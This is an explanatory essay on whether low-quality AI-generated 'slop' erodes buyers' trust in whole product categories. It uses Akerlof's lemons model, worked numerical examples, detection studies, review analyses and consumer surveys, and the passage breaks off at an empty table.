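# AI-Generated "Slop" and Consumer Trust in Whole Product Categories

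## How hidden poor quality can shrink a whole market

Generative AI programs produce text, images, audio, video or software code on request. A seller can use them to make a book, a picture or an app very quickly and at almost no cost, and can do this hundreds of times. Much of what reaches online shops this way is poor-quality material that people call slop.

Someone who buys a bad AI-written guidebook loses the price of the book, but the whole market can suffer a larger loss. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones before they pay, they may offer less for every product of that kind, and the people who make good ones may stop making them. Economists have worried about this process since George Akerlof (1970) described it in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as his example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). AI slop might now be starting the same process in books,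 apps, images, news and hired work.

Distrust of a whole product category is easy to confuse with dislike of AI or a fall in purchases. A reader may dislike AI on principle and still trust the novels in a bookshop. Guidebook sales may fall even if nobody trusts guidebooks less, because a free chatbot now answers the questions people used to buy them for. Shoppers can also distrust a category and keep buying from it because they have no alternative. Each of the three therefore needs separate evidence.

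### What counts as slop

"Slop" meant soft mud in the eighteenth century, food scraps like those fed to pigs in the nineteenth, and later worthless things in general (Merriam-Webster, *2025 Word of the Year*, 2025). In *Word: Slop*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) traced its use for AI content to a Rolling Stone article of January 2024 and a message on X of 6 May 2024, in which the writer compared the word with "spam". Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, adding that not all promotional material is spam and not all AI-generated content is slop.

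Merriam-Webster now defines slop as "digital content of low quality" that people produce, usually in quantity, with artificial intelligence. The American Dialect Society chose it as word of the year for 2025. In *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, Zimmer (2026) reports that speakers have begun to use it for anything mass-produced and of little value, with or without AI.

These definitions describe the content, while Willison's concerns the conduct of whoever shares it: slop is what someone generates mindlessly and thrusts on people who never asked for it. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a review of the definitions, treats this split as unresolved. Willison's version fits a question about markets badly, because a customer did ask for something. A better guide is the cheap digital book that seems like the one the shopper was looking for, "but not quite", an example from The New York Times of June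 2024 preserved in O'Toole's *Slop* (2024), an exchange on the dialect society's list. The sense of slop that matters for buyers is therefore low-quality content or goods made in bulk with generative AI.

Slop has no sharp boundary, but *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) describes three typical features. Slop is superficially competent, so an AI-written work memo has good grammar but may lack substance. It takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and its makers can mass-produce it. The first feature matters most here, because a buyer who would reject an obviously clumsy product may accept one that looks competent.

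Kommers and colleagues also defend slop up to a point, arguing that people want a great deal of content too specialised for any human to earn a living making it, and that cheap AI output fills some of that gap. Estimates of the problem should therefore allow for slop having some value to its buyer while being worth much less than the thing it resembles.

### When the buyer finds out

How much slop can mislead buyers depends on when they can judge its quality. In *Advertising as Information*, the economist Phillip Nelson (1974) calls the style of a dress a search quality, because a shopper can check it before paying. He calls the taste of a brand of canned tuna an experience quality, because the shopper learns it only by eating the tuna. An experience good is a product whose quality the buyer learns only by using it, such as a novel. The cover and sample pages give hints, but a reader has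 to get some chapters in to judge the book.

With some products, buyers never find out whether the quality was good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence goods in 1973, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's (2006) survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A passenger in a strange city cannot be sure that the taxi took the shortest route, even on arrival. Expert advice is the standard case, because the client may learn whether the problem went away but not whether the treatment was the right one.

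*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that some economists also count facts about how a product was made, such as whether food is organic, as credence attributes. By that standard, whether a human or an AI wrote a book is a credence attribute, because readers may never find out, even after finishing it. How good the book is remains an experience attribute, because they can judge that by reading it.

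The distinction also affects which remedies can work. Nelson argued that buyers influence sellers of experience goods mainly by choosing whether to buy again. That influence is weak when a seller lists each title under a new name and expects no second sale, but reviews can at least pass one buyer's experience on to the next. Buyers of credence goods have less experience to pass on. In a laboratory market for such goods with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to how well the market worked, while requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality made a large difference. They cite earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which found that reputation does improve markets for experience goods. Bad reviews would therefore probably discipline sellers of novels better than sellers of tax advice.

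### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof starts with an information asymmetry, in which the seller knows the product's quality and the buyer does not. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a lemon, but a buyer can't tell by looking at it. Good cars and lemons must therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. That is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

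He then showed that the fall need not stop. In his example, the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x, and a buyer values it at one and a half times x. Every car is worth more to the buyer than to the owner, so every car would be sold if buyers knew its quality and had enough money.

If buyers cannot see x, they can judge a car only by the average quality of those for sale. At a price p, up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p and average p/2. Buyers value the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price whatever p is. At a price of 2, every car is for sale and the average quality is 1, so buyers will pay only 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth 1.125 to buyers on average. At 1.125, more owners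 withdraw, and the price keeps falling. Nobody trades at any price, although trade would have produced an average gain of half a unit per car.

In the lemons effect, buyers who cannot judge quality pay only what an average product is worth, so sellers of good products leave and the average falls further. Akerlof drew two lessons from this that also apply to slop. First, a seller who improves a product raises the average a little, but most of the reward goes to other sellers in the group, while a seller who cuts quality keeps the whole saving and shares the damage with them. Second, the harm from dishonest selling includes the honest trade that no longer happens as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

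Hidden poor quality is a milder problem in Akerlof's used-car market than in a market with slop, because the number of lemons in his model is fixed, whereas sellers can use AI to produce large amounts of slop quickly.

### The same model with slop

Suppose a good item is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 6 to make, while a piece of slop is worth 1 and costs almost nothing to make. Buyers cannot tell them apart, and a share q of the items is good. The average item is then worth 10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 9q to a buyer. If buyers pay exactly that, sellers of good items cover their costs only when 1 + 9q is at least 6, so q must be at least 5/9, or about 56%.

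Suppose a shop has 100 items, 80 of them good, and the price is 8.2. Sellers of good items make a profit of 2.2 per item, while slop sellers make the full 8.2, which attracts more slop. If the new slop doubles the catalogue to 200 items, the share of good items, q, falls to 0.4 and the price falls to 4.6. Sellers of good items now lose 1.4 on each one, so they leave, and the price drops to 1 because only slop remains.

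The market reaches its break-even point before the catalogue doubles. With 80 good items, that point is 144 items in total, which takes 44 new pieces of slop.

Society loses at least 220 in this example. The original 100 items were worth 340 more than they cost to make, with each good item contributing 4 and each piece of slop 1. The 120 pieces of slop left at the end are worth at most 120 more than they cost. Buyers in this example pay all that they expect to receive, so they break even on average before and after, and sellers bear the loss. Real buyers usually keep some consumer surplus, the value they get from purchases beyond what they pay, so they would also lose their surplus on the good items.

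When sellers of good items have different costs, as they usually do, the exit of some can drive out others. Suppose that half of the 80 good items cost 7 to make and half cost 5, and that 60 pieces of slop are also on sale. The price is about 6.1, so the makers with costs of 7 leave. That leaves 40 good items and 60 pieces of slop, and the price falls to 4.6. The remaining makers could cover their costs at 6.1 but not at 4.6, so they leave too.

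Buyers seldom see items in the proportions in which the shop lists them, because shops rank their search results and most people look at the top of the list. The analysis so far leaves this out. In the flooded catalogue, 120 of the 200 items are slop, but if ranking kept slop down to a tenth of what buyers see, q would be 0.9 for them and the price would be 9.1, higher than before the flood.

| Situation | Good share of items that buyers meet | Price | Good seller's profit per item |
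| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the flood | 0.8 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Break-even | 5/9 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Slop doubles the catalogue | 0.4 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Same catalogue, slop ranked low | 0.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 |

A lemons effect depends on how much slop shoppers encounter, which can differ from how much a shop lists. A count of AI-written titles in a shop's database is therefore weak evidence of the effect until someone also measures how often shoppers come across them. Ranking can hide slop, but if slop sellers learn to game it, buyers may meet more slop than the catalogue would suggest. Even when ranking does hide slop, it prevents a lemons effect only if buyers form their expectations from what they encounter. A shopper who has read a dozen news stories about fake books may still expect poor quality from a page of search results that contains none.

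### The argument in four premises

Put generally, the claim that slop shrinks a whole market rests on four premises:

1. Poor AI output enters the market in bulk.
2. Buyers cannot tell it from good output before they pay.
3. Buyers mark down the category, and not only the seller who disappointed them.
4. Good sellers then earn too little to stay.

The conclusion depends on all of these conditions. If the second fails, buyers skip the slop, and the only harm left is congestion, in which poor items make good ones harder to find. If the third fails, the bad seller bears the loss from the bad product and other sellers are unaffected. If only the fourth fails, good sellers earn less than they deserve, but the market survives. Reviews, brands and guarantees are the standard counterforces, and they help buyers identify good sellers or put the risk of a bad purchase on the seller.

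The third premise is about category trust, which is what a buyer expects of an unfamiliar product because of its category. In the worked example, category trust is the buyer's estimate of q, and that estimate can be wrong.

### The puzzle about visible slop

A great deal of slop is easy to spot. Merriam-Webster's examples include absurd videos and lots of talking cats, and its editors remark that people found slop annoying and also "ate it up". Akerlof's lemons shrink a market because buyers cannot tell them from good cars. Since viewers can recognize a talking-cat video for what it is, it is not obvious how slop of this sort could have the same effect.

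Poor quality that buyers can see cannot directly shrink a whole market, because a poor product then sells for what it is worth or does not sell, unless something fixes the price. Akerlof compared used cars with Gresham's law, the old rule that bad money drives out good. Both parties to a payment can presumably tell a bad coin from a good one, but the bad coin still circulates because the two exchange at the same rate. Bad cars fetch the price of good cars because the buyer cannot see the difference.

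Suppose that buyers looking through the flooded catalogue of 80 good items and 120 pieces of slop recognise 100 of the 120 at a glance and ignore them. That leaves 100 plausible items, 80 of them good, so the price returns to 8.2, and the only effect of the visible slop is the extra time buyers spend scrolling past it.

Obvious slop can cause a lemons effect only by making buyers suspect the items that they cannot judge. After seeing 100 obvious fakes, a buyer might assume that many more slipped through and guess that half of the plausible items are slop. The buyer then offers 5.5, which is less than the 6 that good sellers need, so they leave, even though four in five of the plausible items were good. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, described this kind of spillover to the news agency AFP. She said the worry about AI advertisements may be less that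 people believe them than that they and other slop "risk people doubting everything" (quoted in Dictionary.com's *ai slop*). She was talking about advertisements, and the same doubt may or may not extend to products.

A buyer who finds slop easy to spot may just as reasonably draw the opposite conclusion, that whatever looks fine probably is fine. Logic alone can't determine which conclusion people draw.

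Mistaken suspicion should wear off in some markets. People who keep buying an experience good will find that most of their purchases are good, and can raise their estimate of its quality. People who stop buying learn nothing more, and buyers of credence goods learn little even if they continue. If good sellers leave the market before buyers correct their mistake, the suspicion becomes accurate.

### What would confirm or refute each premise

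A jump in the number of new products after generative AI arrived is only partial evidence for the first premise, because AI can also help people make good products. The premise also needs evidence that the new products are worse on average than the earlier ones, and that they rank high enough for buyers to see them.

Testing the second premise requires having people choose with only the information that a shop gives them. The premise gains support if they pick slop about as often as they would by chance, or if complaints and refund requests rise after purchase. It loses support if sales go to the better items from the beginning. Many tests instead measure whether people can tell AI work from human work, which is a poor substitute because a reader can fail to detect AI and still see that a book is bad. The premise may hold more often now than it used to, because the superficial competence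 of AI output has made polish cheap to produce. Polish was once a costly signal, an action that shows quality because it costs a poor seller more than it is worth to that seller.

The third premise is the hardest to test, and a study can easily seem to test it without doing so. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) shows how an experiment can test part of it. Participants worked through three tasks over ten rounds and could hand each decision to an AI system from a pool. The researchers varied how many systems in the pool were poor. Without information on individual systems, participants responded to the share of poor ones, but too weakly. They used AI too little when poor systems were few and too much when they were many, and they improved only a little over the ten rounds. If shoppers behave the same way, good sellers suffer more than they should from a small amount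 of slop and less than they should from a large amount, and the line 1 + 9q is too steep.

In the same experiment, participants handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, even when Erlei and colleagues revealed everything relevant about each system. Hidden quality cannot explain that reluctance, so low demand alone does not prove a lemons effect.

Wariness of AI sellers does not confirm the third premise either. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) set up markets for expert services in which human customers faced either human experts or large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Without a rule making experts liable for bad results, customers were, with one exception, less willing to approach the AI experts. This shows a discount on AI, but the third premise requires a discount on honest human sellers caused by slop that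 somebody else sold. If the damage stays with the offending seller, or with products that people believe to be AI-made, the premise is false.

The fourth premise is that good sellers leave, or stop arriving, because the price has fallen with buyers' expectations. Falling income alone doesn't show this. It could also result from dilution, in which the number of products grows faster than spending, so revenue per product falls even if buyers' trust is intact. Another possible cause is competition from AI products that are both cheap and good, which leaves buyers better off. Authors have no reason to withdraw books they have already written, so exit would first appear as good books that never get written. The strongest evidence of a lemons effect would be that good sellers whom buyers don't know fare much worse than equally good sellers whom they do, since dilution should hurt both groups.

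## Whether distrust spreads from poor AI goods to honest sellers

Slop lowers the price of good products only if buyers cannot identify it before they pay and they then distrust other sellers too. Most tests of the first condition ask people only whether a human or an AI made something, but the results still matter for honest sellers. Once buyers treat signs of AI as signs of poor quality, they penalize human authors whose work looks machine-made for slop that others sold.

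### How well people recognise AI work

Early studies found that people were little better than chance at telling AI-generated text from human writing. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reported six experiments in which about 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a machine had written self-descriptions for job, rental and dating sites. They were right 50 to 52% of the time.

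Readers in the latest experiment scored about the same. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two language models rework each of six posts from before 2020 under four different instructions. Each of 214 participants saw one original and three reworked posts. They judged 49.1% of the posts correctly and 37.7% wrongly, and had no opinion on the rest.

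Readers were better at spotting AI text than that score suggests. Those who gave an opinion called half of the reworked posts AI-made, but only a quarter of the originals. They noticed some difference, and their main error was to assume a human author when in doubt. The test was also hard, because every reworked post began as a human draft. A book a seller generates from a one-line instruction may be easier to spot.

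One of the four instructions told the model to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated these posts about a quarter of a point more trustworthy, on a five-point scale, than posts the model had only refined, although no human author had checked the added idea. This result bears on quality more directly than the detection scores do, and it suggests that invented material can make a text more convincing to people who cannot check it.

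Practice with language models makes people much better at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written, and say which were which. The four who did not use language models for writing identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook 51.7% of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. They were still confident, and several took any fancy word as a sign of AI. The five who used the models heavily for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

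The group had only five people, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds matched that of an early top scorer. One of the five detected only a sixth of the articles written by o1-pro, a stronger OpenAI model released during the study. Several generations of models have come out since, so today's heavy users may do worse unless they have gained experience with the newer models.

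People also mostly perform near chance when trying to identify AI-generated images and sound. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that people in recent tests did only slightly better than random guessing, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people often scored at or below chance on images, audio and text. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites research in which some AI-generated faces passed for human more often than photographs of real people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, though material that combined video, sound and text seemed easier to detect.

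There have been fewer tests of music. In 2025, the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries and announced that 97% could not tell which were AI-made. If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, seven out of eight people would have failed by guessing, so the figure is less striking than it sounds.

People also tend to misjudge their own accuracy, as *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments. An ordinary shopper's confidence that a product is AI-made is therefore weak evidence that it is. A few experienced readers could still protect other shoppers if they bought early and wrote reviews.

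### What dissatisfied book buyers write

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for such warnings in reviews of 78 bestselling books from eight categories on Amazon's US site. Three of the categories were about AI, two covered other technical subjects, and three were unrelated to technology. He collected 1,577 reviews between 28 February and 7 March 2026, and 863 of them gave the book three stars or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 language model scored each of the 863 from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected AI authorship, and Dibia counted reviews scoring 5 or more as accusations.

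By that count, 38 reviews (4.4%) accused a book of being written by AI. Complaints about shallow content, misleading titles and formatting were far more common.

| Category | Low-star reviews | Accusations of AI authorship | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
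| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

The 35.1% figure comes from 13 reviews of three books. Nine of those reviews were of one self-published book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*. Without it, the share for generative AI would be 4 of 19 reviews, or 21%. That is still far above the other categories, but 19 reviews is a very small sample. The share in each other category depends on one to eight reviews, so the relative order of gardening and computer security, for example, is not meaningful. Dibia makes no claim about whether an AI wrote any of the books.

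He distinguishes ambient suspicion from corroborated suspicion. Ambient suspicion consists of isolated accusations that use "AI-generated" to mean little more than "formulaic". Two reviewers applied the term to books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Suspicion is corroborated when several reviewers of the same book independently cite concrete evidence. Reviewers of one gardening guide complained that the author did not exist, and buyers of a colouring book found odd details in its pictures. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and reviewers of four of them cited this kind of evidence.

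Corroborated suspicion of one book doesn't spread to others, so honest sellers have little to fear from it. Ambient suspicion can fall on any book, and the risk depends partly on the book's subject. Among reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, self-help or gardening. Books about AI may contain more AI-written text, which would justify part of the difference. Even so, a human author who writes a shallow book about AI seems more likely to be accused of using AI than one who writes a shallow book about gardening.

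Ambient suspicion is only weak evidence that distrust spreads to honest sellers. Dibia looked for this suspicion among dissatisfied readers, who might have given a thin book a low rating whatever they thought had made it thin. Readers who suspect a good book of being AI-generated and don't buy it matter more for the third premise, but they don't write reviews.

A book's average star rating doesn't show that reviewers suspect AI authorship, even when several of them do. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* had an average of 4.1 stars and 4,603 reviews, while nine of the 18 critical reviews that Dibia collected for it alleged AI authorship. The average may still be fair, since most buyers could have been content with the book.

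Books under suspicion did not have worse sales ranks. Those with at least one accusation had a median rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7 for the others, where 1 is the best seller. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. However, all of the books were bestsellers, so any book that had lost too many sales to suspicion to remain a bestseller would be missing from the comparison.

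Using a language model to score the reviews probably did not distort these counts much. Dibia scored 50 of the reviews by hand without seeing the model's scores, and agreed with it in 49 cases on whether the reviewer made an accusation of AI authorship. Two of the 38 reviews counted as accusations turned out on closer reading to say nothing about AI authorship, and one of these dated from 2018. The choice of reviews matters more, because Amazon first shows the reviews that other customers found most helpful, and Dibia deliberately took extra one-star reviews. The 4.4% figure therefore describes the criticism that shoppers are most likely to see and is weak evidence about readers in general.

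### The Replicant Effect

Even before ChatGPT, readers trusted human writers less when they suspected that AI had written the text. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans how much they would trust Airbnb hosts based on their written profiles. Humans had written all the profiles. In the first experiment, one group believed this and another believed that an AI system had written them all. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.6 out of 100.

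In two further experiments, participants believed that humans had written some of the profiles and AI had written the others. They trusted a host less if they suspected that an AI had written the profile. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. AI authorship reduced trust only in these mixed sets, not when participants believed that AI had written every profile.

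The third experiment by Jakesch and colleagues shows which profiles lost trust. Other people first picked out the profiles that looked most AI-written and those that looked most human. The researchers then told one group of participants that the set was mixed, without labelling any profile. Compared with a control group told nothing about AI, this group rated the AI-looking profiles about 0.9 points lower and the human-looking ones about 2.2 points higher, although chance could explain the rise. The average over both kinds was slightly higher than in the control group. When participants had to say how AI-like each profile seemed before rating it, the average fell by 2.4 points, entirely because of lower ratings for the AI-looking profiles.

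This supports part of the third premise. Honest hosts lost trust because other hosts had supposedly used AI text, and only their writing style counted against them. But hosts whose writing looked human lost no trust, so distrust did not spread across the category. In the terms of the worked example, buyers split the catalogue into two pools and lowered their estimate of q, the good share, for only one. Good sellers in the suspect pool might no longer cover their costs, while good sellers in the other pool could gain customers.

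Later studies have found the effect in online chats, dating and email, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024). Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, looked for it in video calls. In two experiments, 2,000 participants watched speakers who appeared unaltered, with smoothed skin and a virtual background, or as an animated avatar. AI alteration lowered trust, especially when some speakers used avatars and others did not. Trust fell even though participants were no more inclined to think that the altered speakers were lying.

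Joos and colleagues found no loss of trust, although AI had altered three-quarters of the posts their participants saw. Participants, who had not been told that AI was involved, rated the altered posts within 0.02 points of the originals on a five-point scale. Airbnb participants saw no AI text but still rated hosts lower. The two experiments suggest that distrust depends more on people's prior suspicion than on how much AI material they see. In the study by Joos and colleagues, participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI did rate the altered ones lower, though this is only a correlation.

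Shoppers probably fall somewhere between these two groups. Bookshops do not announce that some of their titles are AI-written, but many customers have read that it happens. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 viewers and concluded that knowing a video might be AI-made can shift people from simply watching it to searching for anomalies.

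Suspicion can also stay with the item that arouses it. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found that the surer participants were that a post was AI-made, the less they believed it or wanted to share it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an explicit label lowered the perceived accuracy of the text that carried it but had only limited effects beyond that.

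### Why one seller's failure can count against another

None of these experiments let people make a bad purchase and then shop again with a different seller, but economists have a theory of what would happen. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), Jean Tirole described a group whose members each have a track record that outsiders can see only in part. The less outsiders know about a member, the more they rely on the group's record. All the sellers in a group share this collective reputation, and each can damage it.

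In Tirole's model, some members of a group are always honest, some are always dishonest, and the rest behave well only if a good reputation benefits them. When the group has a bad reputation, outsiders place little trust even in members who have behaved well. The members who respond to incentives then gain little from good behaviour, so they behave badly, and the bad reputation persists. A temporary rise in misconduct can leave a group distrusted long after the culprits have left, and this distrust extends to newcomers who did nothing to cause it.

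The model fits a shop full of unknown authors rather well, because a new author has no track record and a slop seller can escape a bad one by inventing another pen name. The model fits a famous novelist poorly, since readers know her earlier books.

A bad purchase should lower a buyer's expectations less if she has more experience of the category. Suppose a shopper has read ten guidebooks and liked eight, so she expects 80% of guidebooks to be good. If she blames the category and not the author, one bad book lowers her estimate to 8 in 11, or 73%. In the worked example, the price she will pay falls from 8.2 to about 7.5. After five bad books in a row, her estimate is 8 in 15 and her price is 5.8, below the break-even price of 6. A shopper who had read a hundred guidebooks and liked 80 would need 45 bad ones in a row before her price fell below 6. Slop therefore threatens honest sellers most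 in categories where people buy rarely and do not know the sellers by name.

The 2008 Chinese milk scandal is a precedent for distrust spreading to honest sellers. Inspectors found melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk appear richer in protein, in the infant formula of 22 Chinese companies. Hundreds of thousands of infants fell ill and six died. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2022) used individual firms' export records to compare the effects on firms with and without contaminated products. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national trend for industry, and the effect on the other firms was 64% as large. Firms that had passed a government inspection did no better than firms that inspectors had never tested.

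So distrust can spread to honest sellers on a large scale, and official findings that their products are safe may not stop it. AI slop may spread less distrust than contaminated formula did. Formula can kill a child, and parents cannot test it for melamine at home, whereas a disappointing novel costs a few dollars and its buyer can read a sample first. Book buyers can also see authors, publishers and reviews, while foreign importers may have had little information besides the country of origin.

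The comparison is more worrying in other respects because slop keeps arriving, whereas the dairy scandal was a single episode. Buyers also had some reason to suspect clean dairies, because many Chinese producers bought milk through similar chains of small farms and collection stations. Book buyers have a similar reason for suspicion because every author can use the same AI programs, and a good record from before 2022 does not prove that an author wrote the latest book without AI.

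### What consumers tell pollsters

In surveys, large shares of consumers say AI content has made them more distrustful. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell advice or tools to marketers, and few of the questions are about a category of goods.

In *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI in Consumer-Facing Content* (2026), released in March by the research and advisory company Gartner, half of 1,539 US consumers said they would prefer to give their business to brands that do not use generative AI in messages, advertising and content for consumers. They were therefore expressing a dislike of AI in marketing rather than distrust of any product category.

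Gartner's *49% of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse* (2026) is more relevant because Gartner asked about quality. The share was 57% among younger consumers. But "content" covers everything from advertisements to novels, and a random sample of 307 people would have a margin of error of between five and six points.

MarketingNews' *La saturación de contenidos creados con IA pasa factura a las marcas* (2026) reported in October on a larger Gartner survey, which asked 1,006 US consumers in May and June 2026 about the effects of AI content. It found that 65% thought brands were producing too much AI content for their marketing, and 57% said it had reduced their trust in brands' messages. Because of AI content, 35% said, they now turned less often to influencers for information and shopping advice. If that is accurate, influencers who use no AI have lost some of their audience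 because of other people's output, as the third premise predicts. However, respondents may not know why their habits changed.

Comparisons over time avoid that difficulty but don't show what caused the change. According to Gartner's *Trust Scarcity Is Rewriting the Rules of Brand Growth* (2026), 60% of more than 1,000 UK consumers trusted big brands in 2025, down from 70% in 2021. Consumer prices in Britain also rose steeply between those years, which could have reduced trust in big brands even without AI.

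DoubleVerify, which sells measurements of the quality of advertising space, surveyed 22,000 consumers worldwide. AdNews' *Australian consumers dislike brands next to AI slop* (2026) reports that 52% of Australian respondents said seeing a brand's advertisement next to low-quality AI content would worsen their view of the brand, while 16% said it would improve it. Across Asia-Pacific, the shares were 42% and 29%. DoubleVerify has an interest in such findings, and it told respondents that the content was low-quality, which a real viewer would have to notice. A report covered in MediaPost's *Quality, Context Of AI Is Important To Marketers, Consumers* (2026) suggests that quality strongly affects consumers' reactions: 42% said that poor or uncanny AI advertisements lowered their opinion of a brand, while 40% viewed polished ones positively.

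The non-profit Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. It found that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. These answers suggest that people worry about being fooled, but Pew did not ask whether that worry makes them trust honest sellers less.

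Even a well-worded survey is weak evidence of what people buy, because it usually counts how many people trust a category less without measuring how much less. Buyers who would pay slightly less and buyers who would stop buying altogether could give a pollster the same answer. In the worked example, good sellers leave only after the price drops by more than a quarter. If 57% of buyers trusted the category less and would each pay 2% less for it, no good seller would have to leave, but many might if 30% stopped buying altogether.

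It is also easier to say one would avoid a brand than to avoid it in a shop, where that may mean paying more or going without. A buyer who distrusts a category can switch to a seller he already knows. After a difficult quiz on spotting AI pictures, readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* trusted news less but visited the paper's website more.

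## How poor AI goods crowd search for stock images and 3D models

Even when buyers recognize slop, it can crowd search results and cause honest sellers to lose customers. This congestion is the main alternative to the lemons effect as an explanation for why good sellers lose sales.

In the worked example, the shop has 80 good items among 100 before the flood of slop and 80 among 200 after it. A buyer who looks at items in random order needs about 1.25 looks to find a good one before the flood and 2.5 after it. Suppose she values the time each look takes at 0.5, and a good item is priced at 8 and worth 10 to her. Her gain from a shopping trip falls from about 1.4 to 0.75. If slop swells the catalogue to 320 items, she needs four looks. The time they take is worth 2 to her, which cancels her gain from the purchase, so she stops coming, even though she knows the shop still has 80 good items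 and would pay full price for any of them.

People who upload slop have no reason to care about this harm because it falls on others. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a theoretical paper with simulations, calls it a congestion externality and finds that extra AI output lowers total welfare once congestion is high.

Congestion and the lemons effect both hurt unknown sellers most, since buyers can search for a seller they know by name. If unknown sellers do worse than equally good famous ones, either could be the cause. The difference is that congestion reduces the number of buyers who find a good item, while the distrust behind the lemons effect reduces the share of those buyers who purchase it, or the price they will pay. The remedies also differ. A search filter relieves congestion, but a money-back guarantee doesn't help buyers who can't find the item.

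### Why mediocre AI can hurt both viewers and professionals

*Welfare Implications of Democratization in Content Creation*, a 2026 article by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu in the Journal of Marketing Research, models congestion on a content platform as AI tools improve from slop to expert level. According to the University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both*, the newcomers in the model are novices, who can use AI to flood the market with barely acceptable work. Their output clogs the recommendation systems that consumers use to find content, so consumers come across excellent work less often and professionals find it harder to stand out.

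Some invented numbers, not taken from the article, show why the quality of the tools matters. Suppose a viewer watches ten videos that a site recommends in an evening. Before AI, eight are professional videos worth 10 each to her and two are amateur videos worth 1 each, for a total of 82. With AI, amateurs publish so much that they fill eight of the ten places, and the professionals lose three-quarters of their audience. If AI also raises the value of each amateur video from 1 to 4, the total still falls to 52. The viewer is better off than before only if each amateur video is worth more than 7.75 to her.

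In this example, professionals do not regain their lost places when AI improves. Zou and his colleagues found that professionals can still gain by using good AI tools to improve work that was already strong. These results come from economic modelling, which can show how the harm might arise but not how large it is on any real site.

The three researchers want platforms to label AI content. Zou argues that if consumers could identify professionals' work, they would go straight to it and the problem would disappear. But Zou also advises professionals to build AI into their work, and the work of those who do would carry the same label as the novices'. A label showing who made something might therefore serve Zou's purpose better than an AI label.

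### A model of searching for pictures

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest websites for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license, such as a woman filling up her car for an article about petrol prices. The paper begins with a small economic model in which AI may help or harm the market.

Each potential seller in the model decides whether to stay out, offer a picture made without AI, or offer one made with it. Some sellers find the first method cheaper and some the second. Each buyer decides whether a search is worth the trouble. If she searches, she sees one picture at random and buys it if it suits her. The share of buyers who search is

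average chance that a picture suits + β × share of potential sellers who enter,

where β measures how much buyers value a large selection. AI pictures can lower the first term, if they are worse, while raising the second.

β determines which of these dominates. Suppose that 30% of potential sellers offer non-AI pictures, and that each picture suits a buyer 25% of the time, the rate Goldberg and Lam use in their simulations. An equal number of AI sellers then enters with pictures that suit buyers half as often. For simplicity, no sellers leave.

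| For every 100 potential buyers | Buyers who search | Total sales | Non-AI sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
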